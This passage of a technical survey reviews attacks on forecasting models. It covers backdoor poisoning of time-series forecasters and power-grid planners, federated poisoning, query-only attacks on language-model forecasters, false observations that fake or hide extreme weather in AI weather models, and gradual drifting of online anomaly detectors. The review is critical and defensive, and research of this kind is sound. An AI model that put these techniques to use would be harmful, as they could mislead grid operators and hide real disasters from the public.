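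### Longer forecasts

Twelve steps of traffic data cover only an hour. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, but it assumes a much more powerful attacker. The attacker is the company that the victim pays to train its model. It can change the data and the training procedure, but not the model's architecture, which the victim can inspect. After delivering the model, the attacker can only falsify a few of its inputs.

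BadTime poisons a mixture of windows: 30 per cent where the true future already resembles the target pattern, and the rest where it differs from it as much as possible. If the true future resembled the target in every window, the model might associate the pattern with some other feature the windows share instead of with the trigger.

The trigger's timing also differs from BackTime's. Temperature, for instance, can affect electricity demand several hours later, so a trigger placed just before the forecast might come too late to have its full effect. Xiang and colleagues find the delay at which each trigger channel correlates best with the target channel, and insert the trigger that far ahead of the forecast. The trigger begins as a copy of real readings that preceded a shape like the target pattern, and the attacker adjusts it repeatedly during training. In the standard set-up, two channels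 carry 14 false values each, and the target pattern fills the first 52 steps of a 96-step forecast for one channel.

Over seven datasets and six forecasters, the average triggered error on standardised data was 0.288, compared with 0.673 for BackTime and about 0.725 with no attack. The clean error rose by less than 1 per cent. For hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the distance from the target changed with the length of the forecast as follows:

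| Steps forecast | No attack | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

The attacker's pattern takes up the first 396 hours of a 30-day forecast with 720 hourly steps. The triggered error of 0.505 is about the same as the clean error of 0.508, so the model reproduces the attacker's target roughly as well as it forecasts real data.

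Xiang and colleagues also report that the attack works on 96-step forecasts when they poison only 1 per cent of the windows. In a separate test with 720-step forecasts, they poisoned 10 per cent. They did not test 720-step forecasts at the 1 per cent rate.

BadTime's strength comes largely from the attacker's control over training. Its training objective gives extra weight to the few poisoned values, which clean data would otherwise outweigh. With an ordinary objective, the triggered error on the transformer data rose from 0.312 to 0.561, and about half the attack's effect disappeared. BadTime also alters individual windows during training rather than the record itself, so an attacker who could only edit an archive could not carry it out in this form.

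The comparison with BackTime is also uneven. BackTime keeps its trigger within 0.2 standard deviations of a recent reading, while BadTime only discourages sudden jumps and values outside the channel's historical range. Xiang and colleagues also describe BackTime as poisoning the windows whose forecasts are already closest to the target, but Lin and colleagues chose the windows where a clean model's forecast errors were largest. If the code followed Xiang and colleagues' description, it tested a different version of the attack.

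Xiang and colleagues also removed parts of BadTime one at a time. Choosing the trigger channels at random weakened the attack most, raising the triggered error to 0.589. Their usual method tends to include the target channel, but a random choice of two of the seven channels would miss it 71 per cent of the time. The finding may simply mean that a trigger works best in the history of the channel the attacker wants to change.

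### Delayed effects

BackTime's pattern has to begin immediately after the trigger and at the same moment in every attacked channel. The temporally decoupled backdoor attack (TDBA), which Liu and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, lets the attacker choose a different delay for each channel.

The trigger network takes an extra input for each channel to set the delay, a bell-shaped curve centred on the step where the pattern should start. The network learns to produce different triggers for different delays. Without this input, the triggered error for one forecaster of traffic data rose from 16.94 to 30.64, so the trigger's shape seems to signal to the model when the pattern should start.

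Liu and colleagues calculate the triggered error only over the steps and channels where the pattern should appear, and measure error in the rest of the forecast separately. On weather data, TDBA's average triggered error over three forecasters was 3.48, and BackTime's was 23.22.

That gap exaggerates the improvement, because Liu and colleagues trained each BackTime model for one delay but tested it on delays chosen at random from six. BackTime usually targeted the wrong steps as a result. On the weather data, even the random trigger had a lower error than BackTime, at 13.42, and a trigger copied from the readings that preceded a natural match to the target had an error of 7.39. On the other four datasets, TDBA's better version reduced BackTime's triggered error by 11 to 30 per cent, compared with 85 per cent on the weather data.

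The figure of 3.48 also comes from a version that would be hard to use in practice, because its trigger network infers the trigger from the future part of the window. That part includes true readings around the target pattern, which an attacker cannot know in advance. A second version uses only past readings and the chosen delay. Its triggered error is nearly as low, at 3.68, and its clean error is much lower, at 10.81 compared with 15.63 for the first version. The second version is therefore better evidence that the attack could work.

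Liu and colleagues motivate the attack with a traffic example in which the delays reach two and a half hours. In their traffic experiments, however, a seven-step pattern had to fit within a 12-step forecast, so the longest possible delay was five steps, or 25 minutes. They also picked a new random set of channels for each poisoned stretch, so an attacker would need access to every sensor in the network.

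### False forecasts that cost money

Chen and colleagues published GridTroj, an attack on local power networks, in June 2026. To choose a costly target, the attack starts from the optimisation problem the network's operator solves each day.

First, the attacker scales parts of the forecast up or down by as much as 30 per cent to find the hours when an error would cost the operator most. The attacker then searches past data for stretches that would have been expensive at those hours, adjusts the most expensive ones slightly within physical limits, and uses the result as the target pattern. The trigger can occupy several places in the history, often one per day, because electricity data repeat daily. While training the trigger, Chen and colleagues also use a small neural network to estimate how much less damage the attack does when the forecast misses the target.

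They tested the attack on four standard model networks with 13 to 123 connection points, using 200 scenarios for each network and task. A model forecast the next day in 15-minute steps, and an optimiser made a plan from the forecast. Chen and colleagues then applied the plan to what really happened and compared its cost with that of a plan made with perfect knowledge. The table gives the average extra cost:

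| Task | No attack | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Batteries and power purchases | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Both, with electric-car charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

In the voltage task, the 87 per cent increase is in a cost made up of power losses and penalties for voltages outside the safe range, not in the operator's total spending. The share of voltages outside that range rose from 0.12 to 0.80 per cent.

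Chen and colleagues also report the damage per unit of change in the forecast. These figures and the extra costs imply that the three attacks changed the forecasts by similar amounts. GridTroj did more damage because its errors fell at worse times and in worse directions. Without target planning, GridTroj's extra cost in the combined task dropped to 17.7 per cent, almost the same as BackTime's.

In one example, the triggered forecast predicted too much solar power. The resulting plan left the batteries without enough charge, so the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging. In a version where the operator could not reduce car charging, the optimiser found no workable plan. The false forecast did not change the settings of the voltage-control equipment in this example.

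Although Chen and colleagues call their setting black-box, they train the trigger network and the forecaster together and report no test on a forecaster that a victim trained separately. They also give no overall poisoning rate. The results are better evidence of what a backdoored forecaster could do to a network than of how easily an outsider could create one.

### Poisoning that only reduces accuracy

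An attacker who only wants to make forecasts worse does not need a trigger or a target pattern. Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues studied this simpler kind of attack on federated learning in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (2026). In federated learning, each participant trains a model on private data and sends only the fitted weights to a server, which averages them into a shared model. A dishonest participant can therefore harm the others' forecasts without access to their data.

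One study used half-hourly records from 20 Australian homes, grouped into pairs with one attacker in each pair. The attacker altered all the energy readings in its training inputs. Some attackers added random noise, while others used a neural network trained to find the changes that would most increase the error of a substitute forecaster.

In another experiment, the attacker altered only the training inputs from 10:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. Sievers and colleagues call this a backdoor because it should damage forecasts only in those two hours. Unlike BackTime's backdoor, it uses the time of day as its trigger and has no target pattern. The attacker doesn't need to alter live data, but can't choose the false forecast or the days on which it appears.

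The table shows how much the error rose in the honest homes at the highest level of noise:

| Forecast | All hours altered, random noise | All hours altered, learned changes | Backdoor, chosen hours | Backdoor, other hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 20% | 46% | 9% | 2% |
| Solar output | 41% | 131% | 48% | 25% |
| Demand minus solar | 27% | 27% | 26% | 4% |

The backdoor columns show results for learned changes. For solar output, the damage spread well beyond the chosen hours, so an operator might notice it. Sievers and colleagues suggest that solar forecasts are affected most because solar output is similar across homes, so a harmful change learned on one home also works on others.

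The largest increase in error, 131 per cent for solar output, occurred under extreme conditions. Half the participants were attackers, and they altered every energy reading they trained on by up to 0.9 on normalised data. When changes were limited to 0.3, the solar error rose by 41 per cent. With one attacker among five participants, the increase at the 0.9 limit fell from 131 to 35 per cent for solar output, and from 46 to 1 per cent for demand.

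### Which results are comparable

The five studies differ in what the attacker controls and in how they measure success:

| Study | Length of forecast | Amount poisoned | Attacker's control of training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 12 steps | 3% of timestamps, 30% of channels | Data only | Distance from target |
| Xiang and colleagues | 96 to 720 steps | 10% of windows, 1% in one test | Data and procedure | Distance from target in the chosen channel |
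| Liu and colleagues | 12 steps | 3% of timestamps, 30% of channels | Data only | Distance from target where the pattern belongs |
| Chen and colleagues | 96 steps | Not stated | Data and, in the experiments, the forecaster | Operating cost and voltage violations |
| Sievers and colleagues | Single values | All inputs of half the participants | Own data and model updates | Increase in ordinary error |

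The papers by Lin and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues use nearly the same settings and some of the same traffic data, so their clean errors are roughly comparable. For models poisoned with BackTime, the average clean error on the 358 road sensors is 18.23 in the first paper and 17.53 in the second. The triggered errors, 17.52 in BackTime's own paper and 22.04 in the later one, are not comparable because the later paper uses varying delays and counts only the part of the forecast where the pattern belongs.

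BadTime's 0.288 and TDBA's 3.48 are on different scales, so the smaller number does not mean a stronger attack. The percentages are not comparable either, because BadTime's 57 per cent improvement over BackTime is a reduction in distance from a target, while the 131 per cent in the federated study is an increase in ordinary forecasting error.

The power-network experiments provide the best independent check, because Chen and colleagues ran both BackTime and BadTime on the same three tasks. BadTime did more damage on average in each task, which agrees with the ranking by Xiang and colleagues, but its lead was much smaller. The extra cost it caused was between 13 and 30 per cent higher than BackTime's.

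Evidence on how hard BackTime is to detect is less consistent. The usual measure is the chance that an anomaly detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen altered point than to a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues reported values between 0.50 and 0.65. Xiang and colleagues found values of about 0.60 to 0.80 on three electricity datasets, and Chen and colleagues found 0.66 and 0.73 with two detectors on power-network data. Chen and colleagues also found that BackTime and BadTime could produce data showing solar power at night, which a simple physical check would catch. Because *TimeGuard* uses BackTime as its standard attack, its tests of defences do not cover the stronger attacker in BadTime.

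For image backdoors, researchers can report the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. None of the three studies that measure distance from a target reports the share of forecasts that came close enough to the target to change someone's decision. An average triggered error of 17.5 vehicles could mean that every forecast was roughly near the target, or that most were very close and some did not move toward it at all.

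## Experiments on false inputs to trained forecasters

An attacker who can't corrupt the training data may still be able to falsify the recent readings that a sound model uses for its next forecast. A formula gives the attacker's best false readings for a linear forecaster, but researchers have to search for them when the forecaster is a neural network, and the damage they find depends heavily on which readings the attacker may change and when.

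### The basic gradient attack

Most of these attacks use the model's gradient, which measures how much the forecast error would change if each input reading rose slightly. In the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker moves every reading by the same small amount, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Stronger versions take several smaller steps, recalculate the gradient after each one and trim any change that exceeds a set limit. During a live attack nobody knows the true future values, so the attacker can instead push the forecast away from the model's forecast for the unaltered readings. Both the distance between the two forecasts and its gradient are zero at first, so the search has to begin from slightly altered readings.

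In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on six large forecasters pretrained on many kinds of series. The most recent readings were the most vulnerable, so by default their attacker changes only the last part of the input. This makes the threat more realistic, since an intruder who has just reached a sensor controls only its latest readings. However, their formula scales the limit on each change with the variance of the input, not its standard deviation. Unless the data is standardised, recording the same series in kilowatts instead of megawatts would allow changes a thousand times larger relative to the series.

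### One reading in many windows

A model that takes 96 hourly readings and runs every hour uses the 6 p.m. reading in 96 consecutive forecasts. Changes computed separately for each forecast can therefore conflict. For example, one may raise that reading by 50 megawatt-hours and the next may lower it by 50.

In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, published in February 2026, Su, Bao and Zhang allow only one change per reading. Let $\delta_{n,l}$ be the change to the l-th reading in window n. If that reading is also the j-th in window i, and its true value at time t is $v_t$, then

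$$\delta_{n,l} = \delta_{i,j} = p_t \quad \text{and} \quad |p_t| \le \epsilon\,|v_t|$$

With $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, each reading can change by at most 10 per cent of its value, so a reading of zero must stay at zero.

Their attack starts with the true series and improves the changes over ten rounds. In each round, it cuts the altered series into windows and computes the gradient for every window. For each timestamp, it then adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain it:

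$$g_t = \sum_{i \,:\, t \in \text{window } i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial v_t}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the forecast error for window i. Suppose three windows contain a reading and have gradients of 3, −1 and −1. The sum is 1, so the attack raises the reading, even though this slightly helps two of the three forecasts. Each round moves a reading by 1 per cent of its value, in a direction that also takes account of the sums from earlier rounds. The calculation costs about as much as attacking each window separately, because it still needs only one gradient per window in each round.

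To find out what consistency costs the attacker, Su and colleagues attacked TimesNet on road-traffic data with and without the constraint. To make the older attacks consistent, they picked one of the contradictory changes at random for each reading. The table shows the increase in mean squared error:

| Attack | Separate changes for each window | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 86% | 3.8% |
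| Ten steps from a random start | 60% | 2.8% |
| One step, using absolute error | 104% | 3.2% |
| Pushing the whole forecast up or down | 105% | 1.2% |
| Unified attack | not applicable | 15.5% |

The unified attack is between a seventh and a quarter as strong as the attacks in the middle column. Taking square roots of the figures shows that the strongest separate attack increased the typical error by 43 per cent and the unified attack by 7 per cent.

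The right-hand column understates how strong the older attacks could be. Picking at random from up to 96 versions of each reading produces a series made of fragments of different attacks, and an attacker could easily do better by averaging the versions. The middle column may also be too low. Two other ten-step attacks gave exactly the same result as the single-step attack, 85.88 per cent, so either the gradients never changed sign or the code did not run the extra steps as described.

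Su and colleagues made this comparison for only one model and one dataset. With the constraint, the unified attack raised the squared error of four models by an average of 10.9 per cent on electricity-transformer data, 25.7 per cent on electricity consumption and 9.5 per cent on traffic. When they computed the changes on one model and used them against another, the average increases fell to 6.5, 8.0 and 2.1 per cent. The separate attacks on TimesNet lost nearly all their effect in this test, changing the average error of the other three models by 1 per cent or less. An attacker without a copy of the victim's model would therefore have gained little by ignoring the constraint.

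### Which earlier results still hold

An attacker who wants to distort only one forecast can use changes computed for a single window, since they don't have to be consistent with changes for other windows. For example, an intruder could alter four days of readings on their way to the forecasting server just before it plans the next day's generation. If the server downloads its whole history again for every forecast, the intruder could send a different version each time, although comparing two downloads would expose the tampering. If the server instead stores each reading as it arrives, the intruder cannot change that reading for later forecasts.

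The number of conflicts also depends on how often the model runs. With 96 hours of history and one forecast a day, each reading appears in only four inputs, and with 24 hours of history the daily inputs don't overlap at all. Earlier experiments that ignored the constraint can therefore still show how much an attacker could damage one forecast by rewriting its entire input. Even when they average over thousands of overlapping windows, they don't show how much a continuous attack would damage the forecasts of a model that runs at every time step.

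### Acting before the next reading arrives

The unified attack is consistent, but it uses information that a live attacker would not have. To choose the change to the 6 p.m. value, it sums gradients from windows that end as much as 95 hours later, and it compares every forecast with the values that followed. In this form, the attack could therefore falsify only a finished record, not a live feed.

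In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil tested an attacker who must act in real time. The forecaster uses the last six readings of a mobile-phone cell's traffic to predict how much capacity the cell will need next. The attacker can change only the current reading. The attacker first predicts the next traffic value with a separate model, then queries the forecaster with the current reading unchanged, raised by a fixed amount and lowered by the same amount. The attacker then chooses whichever of the three versions should cost the network operator most.

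When the attacker could predict the next value accurately, changes of 10 per cent of peak traffic increased the average cost from 0.13 to 0.31. Less accurate predictions made the attack less effective. The increase is large partly because the cost formula heavily penalises having too little capacity. With traffic scaled so that its peak is 1, a forecast 0.1 above demand has a cost of 0, while a forecast equal to demand has a cost of 1. A small shift in the forecast can therefore greatly increase the cost, so the result is not comparable with an increase in squared error.

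The attacker would not have to break into the operator's computers. Miermont and colleagues suggest measuring a cell's traffic by radio, adding traffic with connected phones and reducing it by disconnecting phones that normally transmit all the time. These are real changes in traffic, so a check for false readings would not detect them. But 10 per cent of the daily peak could be a very large change at a quiet hour, and the attacker could remove that much traffic only if their own phones were already generating it.

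### Attacks that only query the model

Some companies sell forecasts through an online service and keep their models private, so an attacker can only query them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked language models using only queries in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*. Language models can forecast a series by treating its values as text and predicting what comes next.

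The attacker submits the true series and a copy with small random changes, then compares how far each forecast is from a target of pure noise. Dividing the difference between these distances by the random changes gives a rough estimate of the gradient. As published, the formula can produce only the random pattern of increases and decreases or the same pattern reversed. The attacker then scales up the resulting pattern so that every reading changes by 2 per cent of the dataset's mean.

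The models forecast 48 steps from 96 readings on five datasets: two from electricity transformers, and one each of weather, exchange rates and Istanbul traffic. The table gives the percentage increase in mean absolute error, averaged over the five datasets, under random noise of the same strength as the attack and under the attack itself. The LLMTime method uses general language models as forecasters. Time-LLM adapts a language model to each dataset, and TimeGPT is a large model trained on time series. The last two models in the table are ordinary neural forecasters.

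| Forecaster | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 6% | 26% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 11% | 30% |
| LLMTime with LLaMA 2 | 6% | 12% |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 8% | 13% |
| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | 7% | 33% |
| TimeGPT | 3% | 25% |
| iTransformer | 6% | 10% |
| TimesNet | 1% | 4% |

On average, the attack harmed every model's forecasts more than noise did, which is surprising for such a crude search. On Istanbul traffic, it increased GPT-4's error by 56 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for noise. But in three of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, noise did slightly more harm than the attack, and in five, noise made the forecasts more accurate. One of those improvements was 8 per cent, so differences of a few per cent may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are generally less robust than ordinary forecasters, but the gap between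 iTransformer and two of the language models is only two or three percentage points. The language models are also several generations old.

Small changes can still be implausible. Major exchange rates usually move by less than 1 per cent a day, so raising or lowering every daily rate by 2 per cent would produce an obviously jagged series. Anyone could also compare it with published rates. The attacker also has to change all 96 readings for a single forecast, so this experiment doesn't solve the problem of overlapping windows. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering the input or looking for anomalies as defences, but test neither.

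*TSFAdv*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, makes the search more efficient by working with frequencies. Any series can be broken down into waves, from slow ones such as a weekly cycle to fast ones that change from hour to hour. The attack measures how much the forecast changes when the height or timing of these waves changes. It uses these measurements to guide its search, which tries random variations and moves toward the most harmful ones.

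*TSFAdv* reports that, with a limit of 200 queries, the attack's median improvement across seven forecasting architectures was 38.8 per cent on one measure of distortion, dynamic time warping, and 26.5 per cent on another, which measures errors in the slope of the forecast. Dynamic time warping stretches or squeezes time to line up two curves before comparing them, so a forecast that puts the evening peak at the wrong hour can still score well, though that mistake could be expensive for a grid operator. Neither figure is an increase in ordinary forecast error, so the results cannot be ranked against those for language models. The paper also reports that existing defences do not work against changes to frequencies.

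An attacker could send 200 queries to a public forecasting service quickly, but would have to finish before the real forecast ran. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on false inputs from an earlier attack that changes only a few readings, and the model learned to produce similar inputs with far fewer queries to the victim. The permitted size of changes also varies between attacks. *Fre-CW* (2025), which steers forecasts toward a chosen target, allows changes of up to 0.25 on normalised data, a limit that doesn't convert simply to a percentage of each reading.

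### False observations in weather forecasts

AI weather models are a demanding test for these attacks because their inputs come from many organisations and their forecasts can affect public safety. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on Google's GenCast, a recursive model that takes two descriptions of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next one. In the experiment, each description contained more than 5 million values across 65,160 grid points.

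GenCast produces each prediction by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps, so an exact gradient would take too much computation. The attack instead approximates each prediction with two larger steps and repeats the calculation 50 times with different noise. Imgrund and colleagues used the attack to create false extreme weather in forecasts for 100 cities two days ahead, which is four forecast steps. They counted a forecast as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold based on the worst 1 per cent of yearly extremes.

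| Target | Increase in input noise needed for an extreme forecast | Change in forecast at a 0.25% increase | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second | 3.1% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 3.0% |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.2% |

The attack makes small changes all over the grid. Imgrund and colleagues describe it as changing less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, roughly what one satellite contributes, but that percentage seems to be the resulting increase in total noise. Independent errors combine as squares, so changes with a standard deviation of 7 per cent of the natural error increase the total by only 0.25 per cent. The changes are still small, but larger than a reader would expect from the 0.1 per cent figure.

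The same method could hide real disasters. Changing the inputs two and a half days before Cyclone Amphan's peak in 2020 made the forecast show the storm losing its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached land. Another attack moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. The attack on the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing because it produced forecast temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a meteorologist would probably question.

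### Do the errors grow from step to step?

In a recursive linear forecaster, errors grow only if the feedback is unstable or temporarily amplifies them before they decay. A 24.6-degree error after four steps of GenCast looks like rapid growth, but it could also arise if the model concentrates the effects of many small input changes in one place.

GenCast's two inputs contain more than 10 million values. If each one changes by about 7 per cent of its natural error, the total size of the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, is more than 220 times the natural error of a single value. Even if only a tenth of the values could affect a given city within two days, their total would be about 70 times that error. If the natural error in temperature is about 1 degree, the false forecast is off by about 25 times that error. The total error could therefore have shrunk while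 the error in one city grew this large. Imgrund and colleagues did not measure the error at each step. A test could apply changes of the same size to forecasts one, two, four and eight steps ahead and compare the largest total errors.

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked another weather model, FourCastNet, which forecasts in six-hour steps. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected after 120 hours. This worked when they could change every variable everywhere, with similar results when they changed only temperature. When they changed only temperatures over South America, the forecast for that region shifted but did not match the target. They suggest that the model dilutes a local change over time by mixing information between locations. They did not test this explanation, and the failure could also come from the method used to search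 for input changes.

Arif and colleagues also report that their changes were smaller than random noise that the model tolerates well. The total size of the global temperature changes was 56.5 per cent of the total size of the noise, and the figure for the South American changes was 10.5 per cent. But the noise covered all 20 variables around the world. Spread over the values that the attacks could alter, the changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise for global temperature and twice as large for South America. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model is more sensitive to small planned changes than to larger random ones at the same locations.

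### From a weather grid to real instruments

An attacker who controls a satellite can change the grid only indirectly, because weather centres combine readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with a recent forecast to estimate the value at each point. This process could weaken or distort the attacker's changes. Imgrund and colleagues skip this stage and change the grid directly. They argue that their noise limit is conservative for one satellite among about 100, and that a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every location about twice a day. Their attacker also has to know the finished grid to calculate the best changes, but the satellite's readings have to arrive before that grid exists.

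Overlapping windows are also a problem for an attacker targeting GenCast, which uses each description of the atmosphere in two consecutive forecasts, first as the newer input and then as the older one. An attacker who alters a description for the first forecast cannot revise the changes for the second. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to keep altering inputs as new forecasts replace old ones, but they do not test a continuous attack. They assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which is reasonable for models whose developers publish the weights. Without that knowledge, an attack that needed 1,000 queries to a system running every 12 hours would take about 500 days.

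An attack can also be visible in the altered weather map even when the forecast looks normal. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) found in *FABLE* that an earlier attack on rainfall forecasts left visible changes far from its target and disturbed the usual similarity between neighbouring places. They propose judging attacks by the size of the changes and by whether the changes preserve correlations between locations and over time. Their method separates the data into slow and fast variations and makes larger changes to the fast ones, which helps preserve those correlations.

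The detection rates for GenCast come from a test of the total amount of noise. Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the natural noise level was constant and known exactly. The test still caught at most about 3 per cent of their attacks, although in five of six cases it caught more than 95 per cent of attacks made with two older methods. The test measures only the size of the changes, and one that checked for unusual patterns across neighbouring locations might do better.

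They also consider checking every extreme forecast against a traditional physics-based model. This could expose an invented hurricane but not a hidden one, because the forecast would not show the extreme weather that triggers the check. Running both models for every forecast would avoid that gap, but a disagreement would not prove tampering, because GenCast sometimes predicts real extreme weather earlier than traditional models do.

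## Experiments on models that keep learning

A streaming learner updates itself as data arrive, so a false reading can change how it treats later ones. In a fixed model, a false reading stops doing harm once it drops out of the model's recent history. Most of the experiments concern anomaly detectors that raise an alarm when a reading looks abnormal and learn only from the readings they accept. The accepted readings shift the detector's estimate of what is normal, and that estimate determines what it accepts next. An attacker can therefore change the readings gradually until the detector accepts a value it would have rejected at first.

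### Moving a detector in small steps

Suppose a detector watches a meter that normally reads 100. It keeps a running average c and accepts any reading x within 10 of it. After accepting a reading, it moves the average a tenth of the way toward it:

$$c_{new} = c + \gamma\,(x - c), \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

The constant $\gamma$ is called the forgetting rate because a higher value makes old readings fade faster. An attacker who controls the meter wants the detector to accept a reading of 150. Sending 150 straight away would raise an alarm, so the attacker first sends 110, the highest value the detector will accept, and the average rises to 101. A reading of 111 is now acceptable and raises the average to 102. After 40 such readings the average is 140, and the detector accepts 150.

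If each false reading is s above the current average, it moves the average by $\gamma s$. For a target at distance D from the starting average and a tolerance of r, the number of false readings needed is

$$N = \frac{D - r}{\gamma s}, \qquad s \le r$$

The table shows how the settings change this number for the target of 150:

| Forgetting rate | Tolerance | Height of each false reading above the average | Readings needed |
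|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 400 |

With hourly readings, 40 steps take less than two days and 400 take about 17 days. A lower forgetting rate slows the attack, but it also makes the detector slower to follow real changes. If true demand rises by $d$ at every reading, the average lags it by $d/\gamma$. The detector accepts the readings only while this gap is within the tolerance $r$, so the fastest real rise it can follow is $\gamma r$ per reading. That is also the fastest rate at which the attacker can raise the average. For this detector, any change to the forgetting rate or the tolerance that slows the attack therefore slows adaptation by the same factor.

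After a sudden real change, such as a new factory raising demand from 100 to 130 overnight, the detector gets stuck at the old level, as does a robust filter that rejects large surprises.

### Limits on memory and on the attacker's share

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a version of this detector for data with many variables. It accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of its training data. They measure the attacker's progress D as the distance the average has moved, in radii. After i attack points against a detector with n training points, the two main results are

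$$D \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right) \ \text{with full memory}, \qquad D = \frac{i}{n} \ \text{with a fixed window}$$

A detector with full memory keeps every point it has ever accepted, so each new point moves the average less than the one before. Moving the average by D radii takes at least $n(e^D - 1)$ attack points. In the meter example, n is 10 and the average has to move four radii, which takes 40 false readings with a fixed window and at least 536 with full memory. Moving it eight radii would take 80 with a fixed window and at least about 29,800 with full memory.

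Nelson and Joseph proved in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially when the detector keeps all its past data. Kloft and Laskov object that such a detector also loses its ability to adjust to legitimate changes. After a year of hourly readings, a new reading would move the average by only about 1/8,760 of the difference between the reading and the average.

The fixed-window formula is exact for a detector that removes the equivalent of one average point for each new point it adds, as the running average does. It also holds on average if the detector removes a stored point at random. Kloft and Laskov tried removing the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the training data more varied and might have made the detector harder to attack. In their simulations, the attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of attack points, and it was faster in data with more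 variables.

The attacker does much worse if genuine data keep arriving as well. Let $\nu$ be the share of new points that the attacker supplies. Each attack point pushes the average outward by a fixed amount, while each genuine point pulls it back in proportion to how far it has moved. The two forces balance when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who supplies 10 per cent of the data cannot move the average by more than about 0.11 radii in expectation, however long the attack lasts. In the example, the detector would not accept much more than 111. The attacker would have to supply 80 per cent of the data to get it to accept 150.

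This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the genuine points. If the average moves far enough, the detector starts to reject some of them, and the rejected points no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores a safe earlier version of the detector and stops the updates if the false-alarm rate exceeds a cap. With a cap of 0.5 per cent, the limit for an attacker with 10 per cent of the data rises only from 0.111 to 0.117 radii.

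They tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary requests to a web server and 69 malicious ones of 20 kinds. An attacker with full control of the incoming data never had to replace more than 35 per cent of the detector's 250 training points. But the malicious requests were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so the average did not have to move far. An attacker with partial control would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack. One attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2 per cent failed in simulation at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16.

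The limit helps a web server, where an attacker can add requests but cannot remove other people's. It does not help with a compromised meter, because the intruder replaces every reading and $\nu$ is 1. The theory also assumes that the attacker's share $\nu$ is constant. An attacker who sends a steady volume of traffic would have a larger share at 4 a.m. than at noon, which could matter for a detector with a short memory.

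The cap on false alarms requires trusted data to measure the false-alarm rate. The experiment used 500 requests for this, so a rate of 0.5 per cent meant two or three false alarms. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, and letting the detector learn from them only once the estimate of the false-alarm rate is reliable.

### Gradual poisoning of network traffic

A year earlier, in *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) had studied detectors that monitor a whole computer network. They used traffic records from Abilene, a network that linked American universities. The detectors use principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across all the links, and raise an alarm when too much of a new measurement falls outside those patterns.

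Before flooding one route through the network, the attacker sends varying amounts of junk traffic along it. When the operators retrain the detector, it treats large swings on that route as normal, so the flood no longer stands out. The junk traffic is real, so checking for false readings would not help.

On clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of the floods. This miss rate doubled when junk added an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the affected links, and rose to 24 per cent when junk added 10 per cent. The team also tested a slow version called "Boiling Frog", in which the attacker adds more junk each week and each retrained detector learns from the previous week's traffic. With weekly increases of 5 per cent, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, another 2009 paper from the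 same group, also reports that the slow version needs much less junk traffic but takes moderately longer.

Making the detector keep more patterns did not help. The proposed replacement, ANTIDOTE, chooses the patterns with a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot inflate, and sets the alarm threshold differently. Under moderate poisoning, the ordinary detector came close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE performed much better. Like a median, a robust measure of spread resists only a minority of bad values, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker who can influence most of the readings in a training period.

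### Detectors in industrial plants

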